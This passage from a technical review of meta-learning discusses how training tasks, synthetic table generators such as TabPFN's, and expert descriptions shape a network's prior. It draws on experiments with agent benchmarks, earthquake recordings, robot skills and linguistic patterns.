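Training the network only on other benchmarks always gave worse results than leaving its weights random. Random weights do well here because the network's input comes from a pretrained text encoder, which already places similar actions near each other. Gill and colleagues conclude that training on other benchmarks overwrites some of this structure.

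In a preliminary experiment with one run per setting, Gill and colleagues found that more practice on τ²-Bench jobs lowered the network's score on the other two benchmarks. The score was 0.74 with random weights, 0.72 after 800 practice tasks, 0.69 after 4,000 and 0.66 after 8,000. On τ²-Bench itself, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.89 within the first 800 tasks and then hardly changed. An engineer who expects some unfamiliar jobs could therefore stop training early and lose very little on the familiar ones.

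An ordinary classifier also did better than meta-learners trained only on other benchmarks, much as in the bird experiment. Gill and colleagues fitted a support vector machine directly to four successes and four failures from each test job. It scored 0.84 on τ²-Bench, 0.81 on BFCLv3 and 0.73 on AgentClinic, all higher than those meta-learners' scores, although the selection of test jobs seems to have been slightly different.

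The same meta-learner was very useful when its training included the benchmark it was tested on. With one success and one failure as context, it scored 0.87 on τ²-Bench, compared with 0.75 for the support vector machine. With eight of each, the scores were 0.93 and 0.87. The smaller gap matches the theory, in which a suitable prior helps most when examples are few. Training on all three benchmarks lowered the score on each by at most 0.015 compared with training on that benchmark alone.

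#### Earthquake recordings

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found a similar effect in seismology. Their networks had to decide whether a five-second recording contained an earthquake signal or only noise. To create tasks, they varied five settings of a simulator, including the layers in the ground and the type of source, using three values for each. This gave 3⁵ = 243 tasks with 420 recordings each, half of them with a faint simulated signal added to real noise. They held back 102 of these tasks for testing. For a harder test, they built 35 tasks from real earthquakes, with 600 recordings each.

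Myren and colleagues compared two simplified versions of MAML with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning. On the real earthquakes, the meta-learners did as well as ordinary training or better in nearly all conditions, unlike in the bird experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but it may be that the seismic meta-learners had more opportunity to adapt. Each method was allowed up to 20 rounds of fine-tuning and was judged by its best accuracy during those rounds. A real user would need extra labelled recordings to know when to stop.

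The researchers also trained a new network from scratch on each test task. When each training task contained many recordings, this did better on the real earthquakes than using a network trained earlier on those tasks, whether by meta-learning or ordinary training. With few recordings per training task and at least five examples per class from the new task, earlier training helped. Myren and colleagues suggest that more training data produces "dug-in" models, which adapt efficiently to similar tasks but need more examples to learn very different ones. On the simulated test tasks, earlier training usually helped.

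### Which kinds of variety help

Training on a variety of language models helped Gill and colleagues' meta-learner with an unseen model, although training on a variety of benchmarks did little to help it with an unseen benchmark. When they trained it on attempts by one language model and tested it on another, the average score was 0.795. When they trained it on two models and tested it on the third, the average rose to 0.835, not far below the score of about 0.86 for models in the training pool. Part of that rise may come from the larger pool always including the better of the two models to train on. Compared with training on the better model alone, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.05.

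Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to model diversity alone, because all pools for a benchmark draw on the same list of jobs. However, they kept a job in a model's training data only if the model had at least eight successes and eight failures on it. On BFCLv3, this left 36 jobs for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT-5-mini's therefore adds usable jobs and more attempts as well as a second model.

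*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training skills in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs skills such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Six meta-learners trained on recorded attempts at either 10 or 45 skills. They then had to work out how to perform five unseen skills from their own interactions. The table gives the average success rates over six training runs.

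| Method | Unseen skills, after 10 training skills | Unseen skills, after 45 training skills |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| FOCAL | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| UNICORN-SUP | 2.5% | 18.3% |
| UNICORN-SS | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| Autoregression | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| The researchers' own method | 15.0% | 24.0% |

Four methods improved with more training skills and two did slightly worse, but the uncertainty is large. The best method's 95% intervals, 11–19% and 17–31%, overlap. The rise also fairly measures the benefit of variety only if the unseen skills are equally hard in both settings.

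The choice of method mattered at least as much as the collection of training skills. Nakhaei and colleagues' own method learns to predict several steps ahead in a compressed description of the robot's situation. After training on 10 skills, it did better on unseen skills than three of the other methods did after training on 45. But its success rate on the training skills fell from 84% to 59% when their number grew.

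#### The same tasks in different proportions

Myren and colleagues tested variety in another way, by changing how often each training task came up while keeping the list of tasks the same. First they trained a separate network on each simulated task and measured how similar the networks' internal representations were. When two tasks had more similar representations, a network trained on one also tended to do well on the other. They used these similarities to sort the tasks into a tree of groups. They then compared uniform sampling, in which every training task is equally likely, with diverse sampling, in which every branch of the tree is equally likely.

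Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it had shifted training away from the tasks most like the test. It raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, where it had shifted training towards such tasks. Myren and colleagues conclude that the match between training and test tasks matters more than diversity for its own sake.

Suppose, for example, that a collection contains 90 tasks from flat regions and 10 from mountains. Under uniform sampling, 10% of the practice is on mountain tasks. Sampling the two groups equally raises this to 50%. The share of relevant practice then rises from 10% to 50% if the new task comes from a mountain region, but falls from 90% to 50% if it comes from a flat one. For an ideal meta-learner, changing the sampling in this way would change the prior.

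The experiment is limited evidence for the explanation because it used only two ways of sampling and two sets of test tasks, and the researchers did not vary the number of training tasks. Their measure of similarity is also imperfect. By this measure, the real earthquakes seemed moderately similar to the simulated ones, but the networks took longer to adapt to them than expected from that similarity.

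A practitioner could rarely use such a measure in advance, because calculating it requires enough data to train a network on the new task. A seismologist, however, may be able to judge from the geology which simulator settings resemble a new region. That would be enough to choose how often to sample each setting, even without a numerical measure of similarity.

#### Why the conclusions differ

The experiments use the word "diversity" for different things:

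| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Test | Result of more variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | Language models in the pool, from one to two | Unseen language model | Average score rises from 0.795 to 0.835 |
| Gill and colleagues | Benchmarks in the pool, from one to two | Unseen benchmark | Little change, still below random weights |
| Nakhaei and colleagues | Skills in the collection, from 10 to 45 | Unseen robot skills | Four of six methods improve |
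| Myren and colleagues | Balance between groups of tasks | Unseen simulated tasks | Accuracy falls |
| Myren and colleagues | Balance between groups of tasks | Real earthquakes | Accuracy rises |

Myren and colleagues cite Setlur and colleagues (2021), Kumar and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that similarity may be more important than diversity. Setlur and colleagues' title refers to a different quantity, the diversity of support sets (another name for context sets). A designer could reduce this diversity without removing any hospitals, by using the same few example patients from each hospital throughout training. A finding about the diversity of context sets therefore may not apply to the diversity of tasks.

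The results are compatible if variety in the training tasks helps mainly when it covers the way the new task differs. Training on two language models may teach the meta-learner to ignore one model's habits, which helps when a third model attempts the same jobs, but learning to judge customer service and function calls may teach it little about medical diagnosis. This is close to Tripuraneni and colleagues' condition that the training tasks must cover the features the new task uses, though none of these experiments measured that coverage directly.

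Some collections may also have been too small. Two benchmarks are very few, and in the regression simulations, networks could fail outside their training range until that range passed a threshold. A pool of 30 agent benchmarks might behave differently from a pool of two.

### Where "outside" begins

Benchmarks often count a task as unseen if its dataset was not used in training. For a network trained only on ImageNet, a separate dataset of bird photographs counts as unseen, even though ImageNet also contains photographs of birds. Datasets of traffic signs and handwritten digits also count as unseen, but digits have much less in common with general photographs than birds do. Averaging results over all the unseen datasets hides these differences.

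Even with numerical ranges, the label "outside" does not predict how well a network will do. Nakhaei and colleagues also trained simulated robots on 20 tasks each and tested them on 10 tasks inside the training range and 10 outside it. A robot finger was trained to spin an object at target speeds between −15 and −9, between −3 and 3, or between 9 and 15. The researchers' method scored 943 on new speeds within these bands and 948 on speeds in the gaps between them. For a walking robot, the outside tasks used body lengths and speeds beyond both ends of the training range, and the score fell from 937 to 788.

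One of the test ranges may not be outside the training range. A four-legged robot was trained to walk in directions from −π to π, then tested on directions from π to 1.5π and from −1.5π to −π. If these are ordinary angles in radians, the training range already covers the full circle, and the test directions repeat the half of it behind the robot. New directions would then not explain why the score fell from 756 to 411. Walking backwards may be harder, or few of the 20 training tasks may have involved it.

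A low score can also mean that no learner could do well on the task. The best possible score is rarely known for real benchmarks, but Gill and colleagues estimated it for AgentClinic. They took 200 attempts by each of three language models, removed the final diagnosis, and had the same model diagnose the case ten times from the same conversation. The repeated diagnoses were often a mix of correct and incorrect ones. They calculated that even a perfect predictor could score only between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the model. Chance therefore explains part of the meta-learner's low score on AgentClinic, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall, because the meta-learner reached only 0.62 after training on the other benchmarks.

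### Features from an unrecorded collection

Chen and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so they knew every photograph that could have shaped the learned prior. Engineers now often start from a pretrained network, which already carries assumptions from a much larger dataset. The meta-training tasks are then only part of what shaped the prior.

The random-weight results from Gill and colleagues show how much a pretrained network can contribute. Their meta-learner received each action and response as 3,072 numbers from text-embedding-3-large, a commercial text encoder used unchanged. On τ²-Bench and BFCLv3, most of the improvement over chance appeared with random weights, before any practice. The context examples account for some of this improvement, but they could help only because the encoder had made successes and failures partly distinguishable.

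This also makes "unseen" harder to interpret. A benchmark absent from the meta-training pool may still resemble text in the encoder's own training data, and outsiders cannot easily check. Gill and colleagues mention that even the encoder's size is undisclosed. A doctor who reviewed every medical task in the training pools would still not know what the encoder had learned about medicine.

Choosing an encoder is therefore another way to choose a prior, although the person choosing may know little about that prior. Testing the meta-learner with random weights, before meta-training, gives some indication of how well the encoder suits the field and provides a baseline score that meta-training should exceed.

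## Case studies of experts who design the training tasks

Most of the tasks in the benchmark studies came from existing collections. Other researchers create their own tasks with a synthetic task generator, which directly tests the broad reading of the claim. For an ideal network, the task environment becomes the prior, so whoever designs the environment should be able to determine the prior.

### A generator for tables

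TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network that predicts one column of a table from the others, where each row is a case, such as a patient. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They treat the generator of training tables as a way to program the network by example. For instance, they generate tables with missing values and train the network to predict well despite the gaps, instead of writing rules for handling them.

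The generator builds each table in six steps, and every step contains assumptions about real tables:

1. The program draws the size of the table, with up to 2,048 labelled rows and up to 160 columns. Most tables have far fewer columns than that, because the designers expect users to have small tables.
2. It draws a causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. The graph has no loops, so nothing can influence its own causes. Sometimes the program combines several unconnected graphs, because real tables often contain columns that have nothing to do with the answer.
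3. It assigns a random function to each arrow. This can be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories. The neural networks use functions from a fixed list that includes the logarithm, the sine, the square and the step. The program also adds noise at each arrow, always from a normal distribution.
4. For each row, it draws random numbers for the nodes that have no causes and calculates the other nodes by following the arrows. In some tables, it mixes these starting numbers from a few prototypes, so that the rows are not independent of each other.
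5. It picks random nodes as the visible columns and the target. The target can therefore be a cause of the visible columns as well as an effect, and the remaining nodes act as hidden influences.
6. It distorts some columns, rounds others into coarse steps and deletes values. Every value in a table has the same chance of deletion. This is often wrong in a hospital, where a missing blood test may mean that the doctor saw no reason to order one.

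For example, suppose a hidden node *h* determines both a visible column, which equals sin(*h*) plus noise, and the target, which is "yes" if *h* is above 1. If *h* is 1.2 and the noise is 0.05, the column contains 0.98 and the target is "yes". If *h* is 0.3 and the noise is −0.04, the column contains 0.26 and the target is "no". The column helps predict the target, although neither causes the other.

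During training, the program hides the target in some rows, and the network predicts it from the remaining rows. Hollmann and colleagues trained the network on about 130 million synthetic tables, in about two million steps of 64 tables each. This took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

However, real data did influence the generator. The designers defined the range of possible generators themselves and chose the settings by random search, training a network for each candidate and testing it on real development datasets.

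#### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On each dataset, they scored the methods from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

| Task | Settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
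| Classification | Tuned for up to four hours | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | Default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression | Tuned for up to four hours | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The scale makes differences look large. If the best and worst methods on a dataset had raw scores of 0.90 and 0.80, a gap of 0.187 on this scale would be a raw gap of about 0.02. CatBoost also did better than the network on some datasets. But on average the network, which was trained only on made-up tables, did better than methods the researchers had tuned on the real data. With default settings, the network took 2.8 seconds per classification dataset.

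The network also generalised to some test tables larger than any in its training. It can do this because its architecture handles each cell separately and does not depend on a fixed number of rows or columns. Hollmann and colleagues expected tree-based methods to do better on tables above 10,000 rows and on very jagged regression functions. The network's advantage may also be smaller in medicine, judging by the conclusion stated in the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

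### Changing only the generator

TabPFN's results do not show how much of its performance is due to the generator, because the architecture and the amount of training also matter. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) kept both fixed in *Shaping the Prior*. They trained the same small network on 40,000 tables from each of several generators, including three published ones and variants of their own, and tested it on 52 real classification datasets from two benchmarks.

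Their basic generator uses one family of functions per table, such as decision trees or smooth curves. A "mixed" table combines several families. Their example is clinical data, in which treatment may follow tree-like rules while the patients' biology varies smoothly. A "realism" component adds irregularities such as extreme values, mislabelled rows and values that are missing for a reason. A "shift" component makes the rows to be predicted differ from the labelled ones, for instance by adding a column that predicts the target well in the labelled rows but is misleading in the others.

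The table shows the average ranking score, for which 0.5 is chance level.

| Generator | TabArena (21 datasets) | OpenML-CC18 (31 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL, first version | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL, second version | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Basic and mixed | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and mixed with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
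| Basic and mixed with shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| All components, with rising difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Changing only the generator raised the same network's scores from near chance to above 0.8. This is strong evidence that whoever writes the tasks has broad influence. The exact ranking of the generators is less certain, because Bouadi and colleagues were testing their own generator, reported no margin of error for these scores, and trained the network very briefly. The network scored poorly after training on 40,000 tables from the original TabPFN generator, but it might do much better with millions.

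Adding a true fact about the data does not necessarily improve the prior, at least when training is limited. Strong realism helped a lot when added to the basic generator, but it lowered the ranking score on both benchmarks when the generator already produced mixed tables. Bouadi and colleagues suspect that the network had too little training to cope with so much variety. The shift component also lowered the mixed generator's score, but they had designed it for cases where the new rows differ from the labelled ones, which the benchmarks hardly test.

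#### Comparing generated tables with real ones

Checking whether a generator's tables resemble real ones might let an expert judge the generator without training a network. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, measured this resemblance for the generators used to train four networks. They described each table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells and how strongly the columns depend on each other. They then took 1,024 tables from each generator and drew a sphere around each table, with a radius equal to the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour from the same generator. A real dataset counts as covered if it is inside at least one sphere.

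The second version of TabICL had the best coverage, at 57.9% of the 38 classification datasets in TabArena. A reconstruction of TabSwift's generator covered none. Networks with better coverage also tended to predict better, but this was mostly because TabICL's second version came first in both. The link largely disappeared once Zhao and colleagues removed each network's average coverage. The four networks also differ in architecture and training. Coverage can point to kinds of table that a generator misses, but it cannot yet replace training a network and testing it.

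Zhao and colleagues had to leave out TabPFN because its developers have not released the training code. In principle, anyone can read a generator's assumptions, but only if they have its code.

### Correcting a prior by rewriting the generator

Developers have also used the generator to correct specific weaknesses. Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, found that version 2.5 performed well on most wave-shaped data but poorly on fast oscillations. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), adding new wave functions to the generator gave the next version strong performance at all frequencies. The generator had already included a sine function since 2025, so the range of frequencies mattered as well as the kind of function.

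The same update extended the generator to spatial data, data collected over time, and tasks that require predictions beyond the range of the labelled rows. Most tree-based methods cannot extrapolate this way, but Prior Labs show an example in which TabPFN-3 does.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes another round of corrections. BeyondArena, a benchmark from earlier that year, had shown that networks of this kind performed worse than well-tuned conventional models on several types of table. One type was grouped data, where the model must predict for a group missing from its labelled rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs changed the generator to produce more realistic grouped tables, very wide tables and columns with many categories.

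In the company's own evaluation, the best variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on both TabArena and BeyondArena. On TabArena, it won 57% of comparisons against the strongest rival of the same kind, a variant of Google's TabFM, and 96% against the strongest conventional model. TabFM is also trained on synthetic tables, and Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* credits its performance to the very large amount of this data and to a mixed architecture.

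Across all of BeyondArena, tuned conventional neural networks still do better than TabPFN-3.5 on grouped data, time-ordered data and large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on the grouped and time-ordered data. For grouped data, Prior Labs also used a slightly different procedure from the benchmark's own, and gave TabPFN each row's group label in some of these datasets.

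These improvements cannot all be due to the generator. TabPFN-3 has about five times as many parameters as version 2.5, and TabPFN-3.5 is several times larger than TabPFN-3 and encodes table cells differently. The developers' reports show that people can choose a weakness and change the generator to try to correct it. Bouadi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that such a change works by itself.

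### Adding real tables

*Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examines what real tables can add to a prior written by people. The researchers continued training the finished second version of TabPFN on 71 real tables, which they selected by hand from two public collections. To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned from the invented tables, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, as in biased regularisation. The generator's prior thus acted as a hyperprior that the real tables could adjust.

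After 20,000 training steps, each on one real table, the average score on the 29 classification datasets had risen from 0.954 to 0.976, on a scale that again runs from the worst method to the best. The network had already trained on well over 100 million invented tables, but using 71 real ones about 280 times each improved it further. The designers had evidently not captured everything that real tables have in common.

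However, part of the gain may come from the size of the tables. The real tables all had more than 10,000 rows, and Garg and colleagues trained on up to 20,000 rows at a time, compared with about 2,000 in the original training. The gain grew with the number of rows, and they did not compare the real tables with equally large invented ones.

The choice of real tables also mattered. Training on about 97,000 tables from web pages made the network worse, even after automatic filtering. Garg and colleagues attributed this to the tables' small size, about 100 rows on average. A collection of 658 somewhat larger tables helped, but less than the 71 selected by hand.

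Developers still disagree about the best mix of real and invented tables. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on invented tables alone, which avoids problems with privacy and copyright. In *FTFM* (2026), half of the tables in the later training stages are real. Its developers make many tasks from each real table by hiding different columns in turn. They first had to remove 15 of their 123 real tables because they overlapped with the test benchmarks, a risk that using invented tables largely avoids.

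### From a theory of language to a prior

The designers of TabPFN wrote down general expectations about tables. Linguists have more specific theories, for instance about which sound patterns human languages allow. They also have a particular reason to care about inductive bias. Griffiths (2020) points out in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that engineers can usually collect more data, whereas people must learn from what they encounter in a lifetime. Something other than data must therefore account for how quickly people learn.

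*Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (McCoy, Grant and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to give a neural network chosen linguistic biases. The researchers first specify the biases that all languages should share, then translate them into a space of possible languages, each of which is one task. Meta-learning on many of these languages produces starting weights that hold the shared biases. The network then learns whatever is particular to one language from that language's data.

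The case study was syllable structure. A theory can reduce the amount of data needed by limiting how languages can differ. For example, languages might differ only in whether a syllable must begin with a consonant, whether it can end with one, and whether the language drops or adds a sound when a word breaks a rule. That would allow at most eight kinds of language.

Suppose a learner meets a new language in which "bat" becomes "ba". This shows that the language forbids final consonants and drops sounds to avoid them. Only two kinds of language are left, and a word such as "ami" distinguishes them, because it stays the same in one and becomes "mi" in the other. An ideal learner with this prior therefore needs two examples to predict what happens to every other word. A learner without this prior would have no reason to expect "kip" to become "ki".

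If the theory is wrong, the same prior hinders learning. For example, a language that repairs words by swapping sounds is not among the eight, so it has zero prior probability.

McCoy and colleagues also checked the trained network with existing analysis techniques and concluded that it had acquired the intended biases. This check matters because the network is exposed to the theory only through examples.

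#### Distilling a Bayesian model

McCoy and Griffiths, whose experiment Well and colleagues later criticised, started from a theory already expressed as a Bayesian model. The model describes each language by an expression built from operations such as joining and repeating strings, and gives higher probability to simpler languages, which use fewer operations. If every extra operation halved the probability, for example, a language with two operations would come up four times as often as one with four.

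McCoy and Griffiths meta-train a network on languages drawn from a Bayesian model, which they call distilling the prior. They report that the network could then learn formal patterns from few examples, much like the Bayesian model. It could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which would require far too much computation for most Bayesian models.

Well and colleagues' longer training runs showed that the network acquired only an approximation of the prior, even though the experts had written it down exactly.

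### When a network misses the rule

*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger gap between what the researchers put into the tasks and what the network learned. In each task, a player uncovers the squares of a grid one at a time and tries to find all the red ones. The researchers generated the red patterns with a grammar, a small set of rules for building shapes from simpler parts.

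They also made a second set of tasks with similar statistics but without the rules. To do this, they trained a separate network to predict each square from the others and used its predictions to generate new patterns. A player who relies on which squares tend to occur together should find both sets about equally hard, while a player who looks for rules should do better on the first.

People did better on the patterns from the grammar, while meta-trained networks did better on the patterns without rules. Practice on rule-based tasks therefore did not give the networks a human-like preference for rules, presumably because they could score reasonably well using the statistics alone. An expert who writes a generator can't assume that the network will learn the expert's strategy, because the same tasks can reward several strategies.

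Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, tried to close this gap by also training the network to predict a numerical representation of a description of each pattern while it practised on the grid tasks. Some of the descriptions were sentences that people had written, and others were short computer programs that generate the pattern.

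Networks with this additional goal behaved more like people. The effect was stronger for sentences written by people than for automatically generated ones, and stronger for programs that could define and reuse their own building blocks than for those that could not. The researchers attribute the effect to the abstraction in the descriptions. For example, "a ring with a tail" is shorter than a list of squares and groups together patterns that share few squares.

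In this method the descriptions serve only as training targets, so the network does not need a description for a new task. An expert can therefore influence the prior by explaining tasks as well as by writing them. As with a generator, the expert has to do this before or during meta-training.

### Reading out a learned bias

A network may learn something other than what its tasks were meant to teach, so an expert needs ways to check what it learned. If the network predicts probabilities, one way is to sample functions from it, starting with an empty context set. The expert asks for a prediction at one input, draws a value from it and adds that value to the context set, so that the next prediction takes it into account. Repeating this at many inputs produces one function, and repeating the whole procedure produces a collection of functions to inspect.

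In the earlier environment with 90% lines, 9% waves and 1% cubics, about 900 of 1,000 samples from an ideal network would be lines. If a real network produced only 700, it would not match its training tasks. If it produced 900 but the expert thought waves should be common, the error would be in the generator.

For real networks, the samples may depend on the order in which the user asks for predictions. Klötergens and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that the predictions of several table networks cannot generally come from a single joint distribution. Such a network has no single prior that sampling could reveal, so an expert should compare samples drawn in different orders.

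The second approach works for almost any learner, including one that gives no probabilities. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, search for the functions that a learner finds easiest to generalise. They use a second network, the labeller, in a loop:

1. The labeller assigns a number to each of a set of inputs.
2. The learner trains from scratch on about 30 of these labelled inputs and predicts the rest.
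3. The labeller adjusts its weights so that the learner's predictions will be more accurate next time.

Without a further condition, the labeller would give every input the same number, because a constant is the easiest thing to predict. Dorrell and colleagues therefore penalise the labeller unless its labels are spread evenly between −1 and 1. To find more than one function, they repeat the search and penalise overlap with the functions already found.

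They tested the method on learners whose bias is known from theory. For ridge regression, the labeller learned a straight-line function, as expected. For a form of kernel regression on the surface of a sphere, theory predicts a preference for the smoothest wave patterns. The first three functions the method found overlapped by 96% with the three smoothest patterns, and the next three overlapped by 91% with the next-smoothest group.

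Dorrell and colleagues also compare two learners by searching for a function that one generalises well and the other does not. An expert could use this to find out how a change in the training tasks affected a MAML-style learner, treating the inner loop as the learner in step 2. But they found it hard to make the search reliable when the two learners are similar, which is likely after a small change. For nonlinear learners, a list of easy functions is only a partial guide, because a learner may do badly on a combination of two functions that it handles well separately.

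### What a domain expert can write

Most of the experts in these studies know about machine learning or language in general. A doctor would find it harder to design training tasks, partly because TabPFN's generator has no place for medical knowledge. Its columns are anonymous, so column 3 may be a drug dose in one table and a house price in another. The generator can make falling curves more common across all tables, but it cannot encode the belief that a particular drug lowers blood pressure. To include that belief, someone would have to write a specialised generator whose columns have fixed meanings. Hollmann and colleagues suggest specialised priors for heart recordings, brain scans and genetic data as future work.

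A cardiologist may see at once that a set of patient records is implausible but be unable to say how often each combination of age, dose and blood pressure should occur, which writing such a generator requires. Rejecting implausible tables would be easier. Bouadi and colleagues already discard generated tables that fail a few basic checks, such as having almost no variation in the target, and a medical check would change the prior in the same way. Suppose blood pressure rises with the dose in 60% of the generated tables, and a filter discards nine out of ten of these but no others. Their share then falls to 13%. However, the filter would not add any patterns that the generator cannot produce. Bouadi and colleagues also keep their checks to a minimum so that the tables do not become unrealistically clean.

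An expert who changes the generator in any way has to retrain the network. Training the 2025 version of TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, which a university department could afford. TabPFN-3 trained on more than eight trillion tokens, the units in which developers count training data, so few hospitals could repeat this to correct one assumption. Additional training on related datasets is cheaper, and Garg and colleagues needed only one graphics card for it. But this approach requires suitable data and changes the prior only through further examples.

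## Experiments that give the learner expert knowledge about a new task

An expert who rewrites a synthetic task generator changes the prior for every later task. Knowledge conditioning changes it for one task at a time, from *p*(*f*) to *p*(*f* | *K*), where *K* is the expert's description of that task. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(f\mid K)\ \propto\ p(K\mid f)\,p(f),$$

where *p*(*K* | *f*) is the probability that someone would write *K* about a task with true function *f*.

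Suppose again that the environment produces lines 90% of the time, waves 9% and cubics 1%, and that a line, a wave and a cubic fit the three data points equally well. If the expert adds "this quantity follows a cycle", the probability of the wave rises from 9% to 100%. If the expert instead writes "this curve never falls", that rules out the wave, and the probability of the line rises to 98.9% and that of the cubic to 1.1%.

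For most descriptions, nobody can write down *p*(*K* | *f*), so the meta-learner has to learn it from described training tasks.

### The informed neural process

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built such a meta-learner by adding one input to a neural process. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A data encoder turns each context example into a vector and adds these vectors up to get *r*.
2. A knowledge encoder turns the description into a vector *k* of the same length. A small network is enough if the description is a list of numbers. For text, the researchers use a pretrained language model.
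3. The network adds *r* and *k*, and turns the sum into the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a vector *z*. Each value of *z* stands for one possible function.
4. A decoder takes a sample of *z* and a new input *x*, and returns a mean and variance for the answer *y*.

The exact probability of the target answers would require an average over every possible *z*. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

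$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid r_T,k)}\big[\log p(y_T\mid x_T,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid r_T,k)\,\|\,q(z\mid r_C,k)\big).$$

Here *r*_C comes from the few examples in the context set and *r*_T from the larger target set. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises any difference between the network's inferences from the two sets.

During training, the researchers set *k* to zero in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the experiment, so that the network also learned to work without a description. Without descriptions, it did about as well on artificial curves as an ordinary neural process.

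### What true knowledge guarantees

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that a true description can't make the ideal prediction worse on average. They assume that the description and the data are related only through *f*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,f)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,C,K)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,f)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,C)\big).$$

Each side is the ideal predictor's average log loss minus the unavoidable noise in *y*, which is the same on both sides. The ideal log loss equals the entropy of *y* given the available information, and extra information cannot raise that entropy on average. In the three-curve environment, an expert who always states whether the curve ever falls reduces the average log loss at an input of 2.5 from 0.36 to 0.06.

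A true description can still mislead the learner in a single case. Suppose an expert says that the curve "rises overall" for every line and every cubic, but for only half of the waves. If the true function is a wave and the expert says this, the probability the learner assigns to a wave falls from 9% to 4.7%.

The guarantee also applies only to the ideal predictor for the training environment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that a network trained on a finite number of tasks may do worse with a description than without one.

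### How much a description can help

Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2020), in *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning*, calculate the possible gain for biased regularisation. They replace its shared vector *u* with a function *u*(*K*), so that each description has its own starting point. With *m* examples per task and a well-chosen penalty, the average loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

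$$\frac{2RLV}{\sqrt m},\qquad V^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|w-u(K)\|^2,$$

where *w* stands for a task's best weights, *R* limits the size of the inputs and *L* limits how steeply the loss can change. The best choice of *u*(*K*) is the average of *w* over all tasks with that description.

For example, suppose a drug's effect averages 2 in hospitals with mostly young patients and 6 in hospitals with mostly old ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. The best shared starting point is 4, which gives *V*² = 5. If the description includes the age group, *V*² falls to 1, and the learner needs only a fifth as many examples for the same bound. If both groups had the same average, the description would not help.

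The description does not have to come from an expert. In one of Denevi and colleagues' examples, it is a sample of the task's inputs, such as the ages of a hospital's patients but not their outcomes.

Learning *u*(*K*), a starting point that depends on the description *K*, means learning more numbers than learning *u*, a single starting point shared by all tasks. Denevi and colleagues' algorithm turns the description into a list of features and learns a linear function from those features to the starting point. With ten weights and 50 features, it has to learn 510 numbers from the training tasks, compared with ten for a shared starting point.

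### Experiments in which descriptions help

#### Artificial curves

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the informed neural process on curves of the form

$$f(x)=ax+\sin(bx)+c,$$

where *a* is the slope, *b* the frequency and *c* the height. They trained it on 1,000 tasks, with descriptions that gave the exact value of one or two of these parameters or none. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on 500 new tasks. Lower is better, and the values can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

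| Examples | No description | Slope | Frequency | Height | Slope and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 292.7 | 196.2 | 80.9 | 222.1 | 43.1 |
| 1 | 218.1 | 165.9 | 47.8 | 192.6 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 34.6 | −1.6 | 45.8 | −3.4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 | −9.1 | 7.9 | −9.3 |

Knowing the frequency helped by far the most. The network did better with the frequency and five examples than with 15 examples and no description (a score of 2.2). Knowing the height made little difference once the network had a few examples, probably because the height can be inferred from a few points. Results varied greatly between tasks, so these averages are weak predictors of the result for any one curve.

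The researchers then changed the environment between training and testing by raising the mean frequency from 2 to 3, keeping the standard deviation at 1. Without descriptions, the network did much worse on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Descriptions that stated the frequency narrowed this gap considerably.

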